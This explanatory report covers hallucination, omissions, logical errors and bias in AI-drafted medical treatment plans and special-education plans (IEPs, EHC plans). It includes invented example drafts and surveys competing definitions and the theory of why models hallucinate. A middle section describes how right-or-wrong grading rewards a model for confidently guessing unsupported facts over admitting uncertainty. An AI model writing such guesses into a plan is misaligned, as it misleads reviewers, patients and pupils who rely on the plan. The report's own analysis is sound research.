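# Hallucination, faulty reasoning and training-data bias in AI-written health and education plans

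## What plans is AI writing, and what happens to a draft?

A treatment plan sets out which tests and drugs a patient will get. An individualized education program (IEP) sets out what a US public school will do for a pupil with a disability. Over the past few years, doctors, teachers and council officers have started to draft such plans with generative AI, software that produces new text on request. The drafts read well and can save hours, but they can also contain invented facts (usually called hallucinations), faulty reasoning and gaps. Their recommendations can also change with a person's sex, race or disability because the software learned from biased text.

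A reviewer may catch an error in a draft, and an error the reviewer misses may still harm no one, so evidence of errors in drafts is not evidence of harm. How easily an error gets past review and harms someone depends on the kind of plan and who has to approve it.

### The plans and their legal force

| Plan | Who approves it | Legal force | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | The treating clinician, with the patient's consent | Usually no statute of its own; the clinician answers for it under professional rules and negligence law | The patient, and the nurses and pharmacists who carry it out |
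| Discharge plan | The hospital team | Hospitals in the US Medicare program must have a discharge-planning process | The patient, relatives, the family doctor |
| Nursing or social-care plan | A nurse, care manager or social worker | Varies; in England the Care Act 2014 obliges councils to write one for adults whose needs they must meet | The person in care, and the staff on every shift |
| IEP | A team that includes the parents | Binding on the school district under federal law | The pupil, parents and teachers |
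| Education, health and care plan (EHC plan) | The local council | Binding under the Children and Families Act 2014 | A child or young person in England with special needs, the family, the school |
| Behaviour plan or lesson plan | A teacher or school | Usually none, though a behaviour plan inside an IEP binds the school | The pupil and classroom staff |
| Plan for a whole health or school system | Ministers or council leaders | Seldom gives any one person an enforceable right; steers budgets for years | Everyone the system serves |

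The federal law behind the IEP is the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), which began as a 1975 Act of Congress. Bateman recounts in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child* that before the law, some disabled children had no school place and many others sat in programs that taught them very little. According to Government Technology, 7.5 million students received services under IDEA in 2022-23, nearly 15% of public-school pupils. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (May 2026) gives a figure of over 8 million. Each IEP names a pupil's goals for the coming year and the services intended to help the pupil reach them. A pupil who needs adjustments but no specially designed teaching normally has a simpler document, a 504 plan.

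IDEA also requires the plan to fit the individual child. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington, believes an IEP drafted by software from little information about the student, and then barely edited, would probably fail that requirement, K-12 Dive reports.

England's counterpart is the EHC plan, which the Department for Education describes simply as a legal document. It replaced the older "statement of special educational needs" when Parliament passed the 2014 Act, according to the Law Gazette, and families who disagree with a council can go to a specialist tribunal. The council has 20 weeks from the request to the final plan, and in that time an officer has to merge many professional reports into one document, a job that SEND Network's *How AI is transforming SEND documentation* presents as an obvious one for AI. (SEND stands for special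 educational needs and disabilities. The post promotes a supplier's product.)

This law will probably change, though not soon. The government set out its reforms in a white paper and a consultation in February 2026. They need a new Act, and the bill is expected in early 2027, according to Tirraoro's *Early 2027 for Education and SEND Bill* (2026) and The National College's *SEND Reforms Expected in Early 2027, Says Education Secretary*. Ed Yourself's *SEND Reform Changeover New System* gives 2029/30 as the government's target for bringing the new law into force. Children who already have a plan would keep it until a transition point, such as a change of school. The law firm Mishcon de Reya puts full implementation slightly earlier, in 2028/29. Either way, the 2014 Act still governs the EHC plans that councils are drafting with AI today.

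The reform has also produced plans of the last kind in the table. Booth and Lucas (2026) explain in *Revealed* that each English council must write a local SEND reform plan and get ministers to approve it before the government will write off 90% of its special-needs deficit. The write-offs should cost more than £5 billion. Keer (2026), in *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision*, calls these documents AI-generated, but this is a columnist's description, not a finding about any particular council. Other governments have commissioned ten-year plans for an entire health workforce or school system. No single patient or pupil can enforce such a plan, but a false statement in one can influence decisions about thousands of people.

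### How much of the drafting AI does

The most detailed figures come from American schools. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a national survey by CDT in which 57% of licensed special-education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024-25 school year, up from 39% the year before. The 57% is based on 275 teachers and the 39% on 378. For a random sample, the newer figure would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance alone would not produce an 18-point rise. The change in wording is a bigger concern, because the earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" and the later one just about "AI", which a teacher could reasonably take to include more tools. The 2025 survey also covered only teachers of grades 6 to 12, which leaves out the primary years.

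Most of this use stops short of writing the full plan. Around three in ten of the teachers used AI to spot trends in a pupil's progress, and similar shares used it to summarize plans or to choose accommodations, such as extra time in tests. About 21% had it write only the narrative part. Critics are alarmed that 15% used it to write a full plan, up from 8%. That 15% is about 40 people in the sample. NPR describes them as relying entirely on AI, but the survey doesn't show that, since a teacher can have a model write a whole plan and then spend an hour correcting it. The 57% figure is a share of teachers, not plans, so a teacher who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who uses it for every pupil.

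People use AI to write plans because it saves time. Mary Acebu, a California teacher interviewed by NPR, used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals for one student, much of it looking through a binder of state standards. In *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, Peetz Stephens (2026) reports on a school district that cut its preparation time in half. In CDT's survey, 64% of parents of a child with an IEP or 504 plan thought this use of AI was a good idea, as did 63% of the students.

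The figure for medicine is larger but less specific to plans. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier source for the figure that 66% of American physicians use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The paper attributes part of that use to AI scribes, which turn a conversation with a patient into a note, and to features in electronic record systems. It also mentions doctors who consult a model for a second opinion. It is unknown how many of these physicians use the models to draft plans for a patient's care. Comparable figures for nursing, discharge and social-care plans are scarce.

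In 2018-19, before chatbots were in common use, the English councils of Ealing, Staffordshire and Suffolk shared a £99,000 government grant to explore AI for EHC plans. Their final report estimated savings of around 25%. The barristers de Coverley and Hirschmann (2025) recount this history in *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans* and point to newer tools in Stoke-on-Trent and Somerset. By 2026, some of this work had moved beyond trials. One supplier, Agilisys, counts 6,939 uses of its drafting tool across 25 councils between September 2025 and July 2026, which would be roughly one in six of England's 153 education authorities. The company treats each use as one more child supported. This probably overstates the number of children, because an officer can run the tool twice on the same case, but it would still be in the thousands even with substantial double counting.

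### What the software does

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, its *training data*, to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. To write, it predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, the two examples in the Department for Education's (2023) policy paper on generative AI, work this way. The *prompt* is everything the model receives for a task, including the instructions and perhaps a blank template or forty pages of reports. *Retrieval* means that other software first searches a collection, such as clinical guidelines or a patient's record, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Acebu told NPR that she "trained" her school's chatbots on state standards and assessments. In products like these, that usually means giving the model files to consult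 without changing the model itself.

General knowledge in a generated plan, such as the usual dose of a drug or the usual goals for a pupil with dyslexia, can come from the training data. Facts about the particular patient or pupil almost always have to come from the prompt. If the prompt lacks them, the model can still produce a fluent sentence, because it has learned from a lot of text about similar people.

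Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability and technology, told NPR that pattern recognition is to some extent "inherently incompatible" with a process that the law requires to be individual. The objection seems too strong as stated, though it is much more convincing when the prompt is only two lines long. A model given a full set of assessments has plenty of individual material to work from, and NPR cites research in which teachers using AI wrote IEPs at least as good as those they wrote alone.

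### From reports to a signed plan

To write an EHC plan for an imaginary seven-year-old with a language disorder, the council first gathers advice from an educational psychologist, a speech therapist, the school, health and social-care services, and the parents. Errors can enter at this stage, since a hearing test may be three years old or a report may never arrive. More recently, AI may also have written part of a report. Kenney's *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans* describes government-backed guidance that allows school staff to draft ordinary support plans with AI but tells them not to leave contributions to EHC plans to it without significant professional review. If a school uses AI and skips that review, the council's model will be summarizing another model's unchecked output.

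The next step is the prompt. The supplier of a council tool has already written most of it, and the officer's job is to upload the right files. If the officer leaves one out or attaches another child's, the error affects every later step. An American teacher using a consumer chatbot writes the prompt herself, and two sensible rules conflict. She should remove anything that might identify the pupil, to protect privacy, but include as much about the pupil as she can, to get an individual plan. District-approved tools ease this conflict somewhat because the district has checked how the vendor handles data, as the researcher Olivia Coleman told Education Week (2025).

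Suppose the speech therapist recommended one hour a week of one-to-one therapy. The model's draft might say two hours, or omit the therapy. It might also say "regular access to speech and language support", which sounds fine but gives the parents almost nothing to enforce.

A person then edits the draft. Somerset Council's *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool* promises that officers "always review, edit, and approve every draft plan" before a family sees it, and adds that the tool makes no decisions about support. Children and Families Newcastle's *The Role of AI in the EHCP Process* makes the case worker responsible for all the content, however it was written. Both documents state policy, and evidence of how well the checking works has to come from elsewhere. Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. An officer who doubts the two hours can look up the therapist's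 report, and de Coverley and Hirschmann note that software can already link each item of provision to its source document. Such links don't reveal the missing therapy. To notice that, the officer has to read the reports in full, which is a large part of the work the tool is meant to save.

The reviewer also has to know what a good plan looks like. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which over half of special educators finished their training without feeling ready to write an IEP on their own. Those educators are the most tempted to use a ready-made draft and perhaps the least likely to see what is wrong with it.

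After the officer, the family gets the draft and has at least 15 days to comment. Parents know the child, so they can catch errors, probably more easily if they know how the council or school produced the text. Under guidance on the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* page, everyone on an IEP team, including families, should know how AI tools handle the plan's documents and data. The council then issues the final plan, and the school acts on it. The therapist may still read it and see that it does not match her advice. If nobody notices, the error harms the child, who goes without the therapy.

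A treatment plan can go through far fewer steps. One doctor may write the prompt, read the output and sign the order within a few minutes, without a family comment period or a second official. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect the physician to review every output and take responsibility for it.

### Why an error in a plan lasts

A plan goes to people such as teaching assistants, night nurses and staff at a new school, who saw neither the prompt nor the source documents but must follow the plan as part of their job. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer themselves, usually knows that a machine wrote it, and can ask again or ignore it if it is bad.

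A school district must by law deliver the services in an IEP, including any that the model got wrong. If the draft left out a service, the family may have to fight to restore it. The law requires only one review a year for IEPs and EHC plans, so a mistake in September can stand until the following September unless someone asks for an earlier review. The lawyers De Coverley and Hirschmann think families will inevitably challenge councils whose tools generate EHC plans without adequate human oversight, on the ground that the official never properly considered the evidence.

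Plans are also used to write later plans. A teacher usually starts next year's IEP from this year's, and clinicians routinely copy text from old notes into new ones. A mistaken diagnosis in a signed plan therefore becomes source material for the next draft. A model that repeats the diagnosis is reproducing its source accurately, and a reviewer who compares the new draft with the old file will find that they agree.

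## What kinds of error do generated plans contain?

Whether a sentence in a plan counts as an error depends on what a reviewer checks it against. If a model correctly copies a wrong diagnosis from last year's plan, the new draft will match the file and still be wrong about the patient. Researchers use both kinds of check and often call the errors found by either one "hallucination". They disagree about whether the term also covers omissions and bad arithmetic.

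### Seven kinds of error

A *factual error* is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong drug interaction. A *faithfulness error* is a statement that contradicts the source documents (the records and reports behind the plan) or appears nowhere in them. Many errors are both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the regulator rejected it. The summary contradicts the article and is also false, because the regulator did approve the vaccine.

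A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of AI summaries, the source passage claims that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) had earlier sorted names and other details missing from a source into true and false ones. A plan might mention a patient's high blood pressure when he does have it but nobody recorded it. Such a line is still a problem because a reviewer who has only the file can't tell it from an invention, and the model may make the same guess about another patient and be wrong.

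Errors are more dangerous when the draft is consistent with the file. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultation, describes a plan that GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan started HIV drugs immediately, although a randomized trial had found that this causes more deaths than waiting. Nonspecialists might well have thought the plan sound. Checking it against the patient's notes would not have revealed the error, which was in medical knowledge rather than in the patient's details.

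*Fabrication* means inventing a detail or a source, such as an appointment nobody made or a study nobody ran. An invented detail about a patient is a faithfulness error, while an invented study is a factual error. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) recounts a case in which a user asked for the paper behind some claims about tick behaviour. The AI tool gave a full reference that listed known experts as the authors, but the paper did not exist. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fabrication from contradiction, in which a model's statement conflicts with real facts. A reviewer can settle a contradiction by checking a document, but when a source is fabricated, the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking for it.

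An *omission* leaves out something the plan needed. Finding omissions means reading in the opposite direction, from the sources to the draft. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians do both. They checked each sentence of an AI-written note against the transcript of the consultation, and they also went through the transcript to see what had failed to reach the note. They counted a missing sentence only if it was clinically relevant, so an omission always involves a judgement about what the document was for. (How common omissions are in treatment plans is a separate matter.)

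A *logical error* is a wrong step from given facts to a conclusion. The simplest kind is a mistake in arithmetic. A plan can also put events in the wrong order, for example by scheduling the review of a new drug for the week before the patient starts it. It can also contradict itself. Page 2 of an EHC plan might describe a child who cannot climb stairs, while page 9 places her in an upstairs classroom. Errors about cause are harder to see. Suppose one report records that a pupil changed schools in January, and another that her reading got worse in the spring. If a draft says that the move caused the decline, both facts are right but the link between them is invented, so the claim is unfaithful as well as illogical. Asgari and colleagues count false causal links as a type of hallucination, and in one of their prompts they instructed the model not to add causes that the physician had not given.

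Readers cannot detect the remaining two kinds of error from a single draft. A *biased recommendation* changes with a person's sex, race or disability without good reason. Pregnancy is a good reason to change a drug, but a surname is not. A low reading target for a Black pupil may look sensible until someone gives the model the same file with the pupil described as white and gets a higher target. Tests for bias work roughly this way.

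*Instability* means that a model gives different plans for the same input. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model asked which protein the drug targets sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical. Instability isn't always an error, since two good teachers would also write different goals for the same pupil. A stable model can also be wrong, because it can repeat the same error every time.

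Some statements in a plan are not yet true or false. Afroogh et al. (2025), in *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, propose sorting medical answers into those people can verify now, those they can examine only tentatively, and predictions. A pupil's reading target is closest to a prediction. Missing it next June would not make the target a factual error, but a reviewer can still check today whether anything in her record supports it. The physician Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, similarly distinguishes unverified statements in medical notes from false ones.

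### Two plans, line by line

A model drafts a hospital discharge plan for an imaginary 71-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. His doctors have stopped metformin, a common diabetes drug, because his eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is 26, and doctors should not use metformin below 30. Another model drafts an individualized education program (IEP) for an imaginary third-grader who reads 42 words a minute. The two drafts contain four errors.

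| Source documents | Draft | Error | Who could notice from the draft alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped metformin on 3 March, eGFR 26 | "Continue metformin 500 mg twice a day" | Faithfulness error (contradiction) | The patient, if he remembers the doctor stopping it |
| Diabetes clinic will write with a date | "Diabetes clinic, 20 March, 10:30" | Fabrication | Nobody |
| Repeat kidney blood test within a week | Nothing | Omission | A clinician who would expect the test |
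| Reads 42 words a minute | "Will improve by 25%, to 60 words a minute" | Logical error (arithmetic) | Anyone who does the sum |

The metformin line looks ordinary because so many people with type 2 diabetes take the drug. If the draft mentioned the patient's kidney problem elsewhere, a pharmacist who saw only the draft would have grounds to object, and the draft would also contain a logical error because its sections would contradict each other. The patient may remember the doctor telling him to stop taking metformin, but he could just as easily assume that someone had changed their mind.

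The false appointment probably looks more reliable than the truth ("the clinic will write to you") would have, because it is precise. One call to the clinic would show that it is wrong. The missing blood test makes the metformin error worse, because a kidney test a week after discharge would be the most likely way for his family doctor to notice the error.

TechTarget reports that researchers examined 100 medical summaries by GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found hallucinations from both models in categories including medication instructions and follow-up.

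Simple arithmetic is enough to find the mistake in the IEP. A 25% gain on 42 words a minute gives 52.5, while reaching 60 would take a gain of about 43%. It isn't clear from the draft alone which figure the team meant. If everyone signs it and the girl reads 54 words a minute the following spring, she will have beaten the 25% goal but missed the goal of 60. The school and her parents could then each cite the same sentence to support their view of whether she succeeded.

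The same sentence could also contain an error that checking the arithmetic would not reveal. If the reading test had shown 24 words a minute and the model had swapped the digits, the draft would look the same. A reviewer who had just corrected the percentage might well think they had checked the whole sentence. The teacher who hears her read every day would be more likely to notice the error.

### The argument over the word

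Some doctors have disliked the term "hallucination" almost since chatbots arrived. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used it as their example of a metaphor that people should consider replacing. *Black Box Warning* preferred "confabulation" as the word clinicians would recognize for statements that are coherent, confident and wrong.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, give the fullest version of the case. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, such as a voice in a silent room. A language model that writes text perceives nothing. Its errors look more like confabulation, in which people with memory disorders fill a gap with a plausible story and have no intention to deceive. The paper keeps "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which can insert words when there was no speech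 to transcribe. By this rule an AI scribe could do both: hallucinate while transcribing the consultation and confabulate while writing the note. If a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, de Boer and colleagues call it "misinformed" and use neither term.

The psychiatric distinction seems right, but "confabulation" also has a second meaning. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that sets the software's random choices. By this definition, an invented appointment is a confabulation if the model dates it 20 March on one run and 2 April on the next, but a wrong instruction to continue metformin is not if it appears on every run. The National Academy of Medicine uses "hallucination" and "confabulation" as synonyms. Readers therefore have to check how each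 study defines "confabulation".

"Fabrication" is a plainer term and needs no theory of the mind, but it covers too little. Metformin is a real drug that this patient took, so the draft's error in continuing it was not a fabrication. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinated sentences. Another 30% were negations, and the rest were errors of context or cause.

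Other proposed terms are used less. In *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024), Bélisle-Pipon takes up the suggestion of the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater that the right word is "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) lists a 2023 proposal for "AI misinformation". In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues think it unrealistic to ban or replace "hallucination" now. They are probably right, and the choice of word matters less than which errors people count as hallucinations.

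### What counts as a hallucination?

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) defines hallucination very broadly, as any output that is factually wrong, inconsistently reasoned or unsupported by authoritative medical evidence, if the error could change a decision about a patient's care. It divides hallucinations into twelve types, which cover errors such as inventing a drug, prescribing amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, faulty reasoning and stereotyped judgements about patients from minority groups. The National Academy of Medicine lists such stereotyping as a separate risk. None of the twelve types is for omission, although in some of the examples a model overlooks a fact and then recommends the wrong thing.

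One argument for this broad definition is that a patient who takes the wrong drug is just as badly off whether the cause was faulty reasoning or an invention. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* describes this as viewing hallucination mainly through its potential harm. But the twelve types are hard to tell apart. The example of a "reasoning hallucination" is the claim that lung infections are the main cause of heart failure, which could equally be a factual error. Heydari and Alavi note that agreement between the study's raters was only moderate.

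Liu and colleagues propose a narrower, formal definition. The tester must choose a reference that determines what counts as true, decide how much of it the model can see, and specify which source takes precedence if two conflict. The tester then breaks the model's output into separate claims. Given the input $x$, each claim $c$ receives a value $T(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if $T(x,c) = \text{false}$ for at least one claim.

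A draft that copies a mistaken diagnosis from the hospital record contains a hallucination if it is checked against the patient's actual condition, but not if it is checked against the record. Omissions don't count as hallucinations under either standard, because a missing blood test is not a claim that could be true or false. Planning errors don't count either. If a draft correctly reported that the doctors had stopped metformin because of the man's kidneys, and then restarted it anyway, Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error, because the model described the patient correctly but chose the wrong action. Kim and colleagues, however, would include it under a type they call "decision-making hallucination".

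Two other schemes distinguish hallucination from other errors differently. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, reserves "hallucination" for unsupported facts about the real world and calls any other incorrect output an "error". It isn't fully consistent, since it also labels a misread question a "faithfulness hallucination". Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, sorted GPT-4's mistakes on cancer notes into comprehension errors and reasoning errors. They treat hallucination as one small type of comprehension error, in which the model makes up information that is irrelevant to the question. They classify ignoring information needed for the answer as a reasoning error called "stark omission".

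Applied to the four errors in the invented drafts, the five definitions would give roughly these results. Some of the cells are judgement calls.

| Definition | "Continue metformin" | Invented appointment | Missing blood test | "25%, to 60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | No type for it | Hallucination |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Omission | Hallucination, unless a source gives 60 |
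| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination if the record lists every appointment, otherwise unknown | Not a claim | Hallucination, since the sum is false |
| *HalluScore* | Hallucination | Hallucination | Error | Error |
| Kenaston and colleagues | Reasoning error | Hallucination | Reasoning error | Reasoning error |

The same two drafts therefore contain one to three hallucinations, depending on which of the five definitions is used. None of the definitions counts the missing blood test as a hallucination, so a hospital that asked a supplier only for its "hallucination rate" would learn nothing about omissions.

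Different definitions can also make similar findings sound opposed. When physicians audited the hallucinations that remained in Kim and colleagues' experiments, they traced 64 to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning. Kenaston and colleagues attributed 85.4% of GPT-4's errors to reasoning. A reader might conclude from the first paper that hallucination is mostly bad reasoning, and from the second that hallucination is a minor problem compared with bad reasoning. But the 85.4% includes factual errors, which Kenaston and colleagues class as a kind of reasoning error and which made up about a fifth of the errors in their breast and pancreatic cancer notes.

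Heydari and Alavi found no consensus on the definition in the 21 publications they reviewed, which is partly why they did not try to pool the results. An agreed scheme does seem possible, since two annotators who applied Kenaston and colleagues' written rubric agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This shows that people can apply a clear scheme consistently, but not that this rubric is the best one.

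For plans, the narrower usage is more helpful, with "hallucination" meaning a false or unsupported statement, and omissions and logical errors named separately. Concern about harm doesn't require a broader term, because reviewers can grade severity on its own. Asgari and colleagues did this by marking an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Kim and colleagues' definition of medical hallucination excludes invented details that could not affect a decision, so someone has to judge the potential harm before counting the error.

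Naming the errors separately also helps prevent them, because the remedies differ. Liu and colleagues expect retrieval to work well when the missing information is a fact in a document, and less well when the model has to infer something. A search that adds the entry of 3 March to the prompt could stop the model from continuing metformin. It would not correct the reading target, because the model already had the 42 and got the sum wrong.

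## Why do language models invent facts and reason badly?

The wrong metformin instruction and the wrong reading target probably have different causes. Researchers can explain fairly well why models invent missing facts, but less well why they fail to use the facts they have.

### How training produces a plausible guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous collection of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every fragment that could come next. It then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into a useful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

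In pretraining, the model's loss on each fragment of text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over many documents, the model minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies in the text. If hospital letters gave the dose of ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, as 5 mg about 60% of the time, the model would do best by giving 5 mg a probability of about 0.6.

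Now suppose the model drafts a plan for a woman whose file lists a dose of 2.5 mg. A dose given earlier in a document is usually repeated later, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to "2.5". If the file omits the dose, the probabilities return to their usual proportions, and the model will most likely write "5 mg". Either way, the dose appears without qualification. "Dose not recorded" would be accurate, but finished letters seldom contain those words, so the model probably assigns them a low probability.

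Kim and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, blame training that prioritizes likely words over accurate ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, agree that training is the source, but do not think predicting one word at a time is the cause, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue that any program that learned to imitate the distribution of real text would make errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

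### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes errors. They begin with a task that is easier than writing: looking at a finished statement and deciding whether it is valid. Half the statements in this test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. A statement passes if the model would write it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. The limit is

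$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that it gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and the share of real text they make up.

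The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. So a well-calibrated model that gets 10% of the test wrong will write errors at least about 20% of the time.

The factor of two arises because both kinds of mistake on the test add to the errors in the model's writing. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors as valid. Each of them has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its writing must then be low-probability statements, and nearly all of these are errors because there are so few valid statements. In total, about two tenths of the model's writing is wrong, which is twice its error rate on the test.

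Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high could lower its training loss by scaling them down. But the limit doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. It would be very bad at imitating text, and its $\delta$ would be large. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates can be higher.

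The theorem extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in that framework is whatever the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct sentence about a private patient. The 2025 version suits plans better because it includes prompts and allows any set of statements to count as the errors.

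### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow a pattern, so a model can get them right without having seen them, but birthdays follow no such pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items turned up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all.

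The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \varepsilon_N - 2/m, \qquad \varepsilon_N = (6\ln N + 35)/\sqrt{N} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections matter when $N$ is small. With a million examples, $\varepsilon_N$ subtracts almost 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees errors on only about 8% of birthdays. With 100 million, it subtracts about 1.5 points.

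The usual dose of ramipril appears in many documents, but the right dose for a very rare metabolic disease, or teaching advice for a pupil with a rare syndrome, may appear in just one. Text about some groups of people is also scarcer, which is one cause of biased plans. The dose that a particular woman takes has to come from the prompt, and the theorem does not predict how often a model will get that dose wrong when the prompt includes it.

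### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training removes many errors, including popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way. The exception, WildBench, gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained invented facts.

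This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of any particular model's guessing comes from them, but some evidence fits it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

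$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip.)

In the plan for the woman on ramipril, the dose field is empty in the source documents, and the model must either write "5 mg" or leave a gap. A gap always scores 0. The expected score for writing "5 mg" depends on the model's confidence and on the grading:

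| Chance that 5 mg is right | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold 0.75 (error costs 3) | Threshold 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the model scores best by always filling in the dose. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it should leave the dose blank at 60% confidence and fill it in at 80%, though it would still be wrong one time in five at that level.

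Even the stricter threshold doesn't quite suit a plan. At 95% confidence the model should write "5 mg" although no document contains the dose, which would be a faithfulness error even if the dose were right. For doses, a better rule is probably to copy what is in the record and mark whatever is missing. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the use. This is less of a problem for a hospital buying a tool to draft discharge plans, since it knows how the tool will be used and could set its own penalties.

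### Building on a false premise

A false statement in the prompt can cause more trouble than missing information. Medical text that mentions a raised test result usually goes on to interpret it, and almost never says that the test does not exist. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text will therefore tend to interpret the result too, even if the test is made up.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The models produced 5,400 answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated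 on the invented detail.

Without a warning in the prompt, the models did so in 50% to 82% of cases. (Medical Economics (2025) gives the top figure as 83%.) Adding a warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%.

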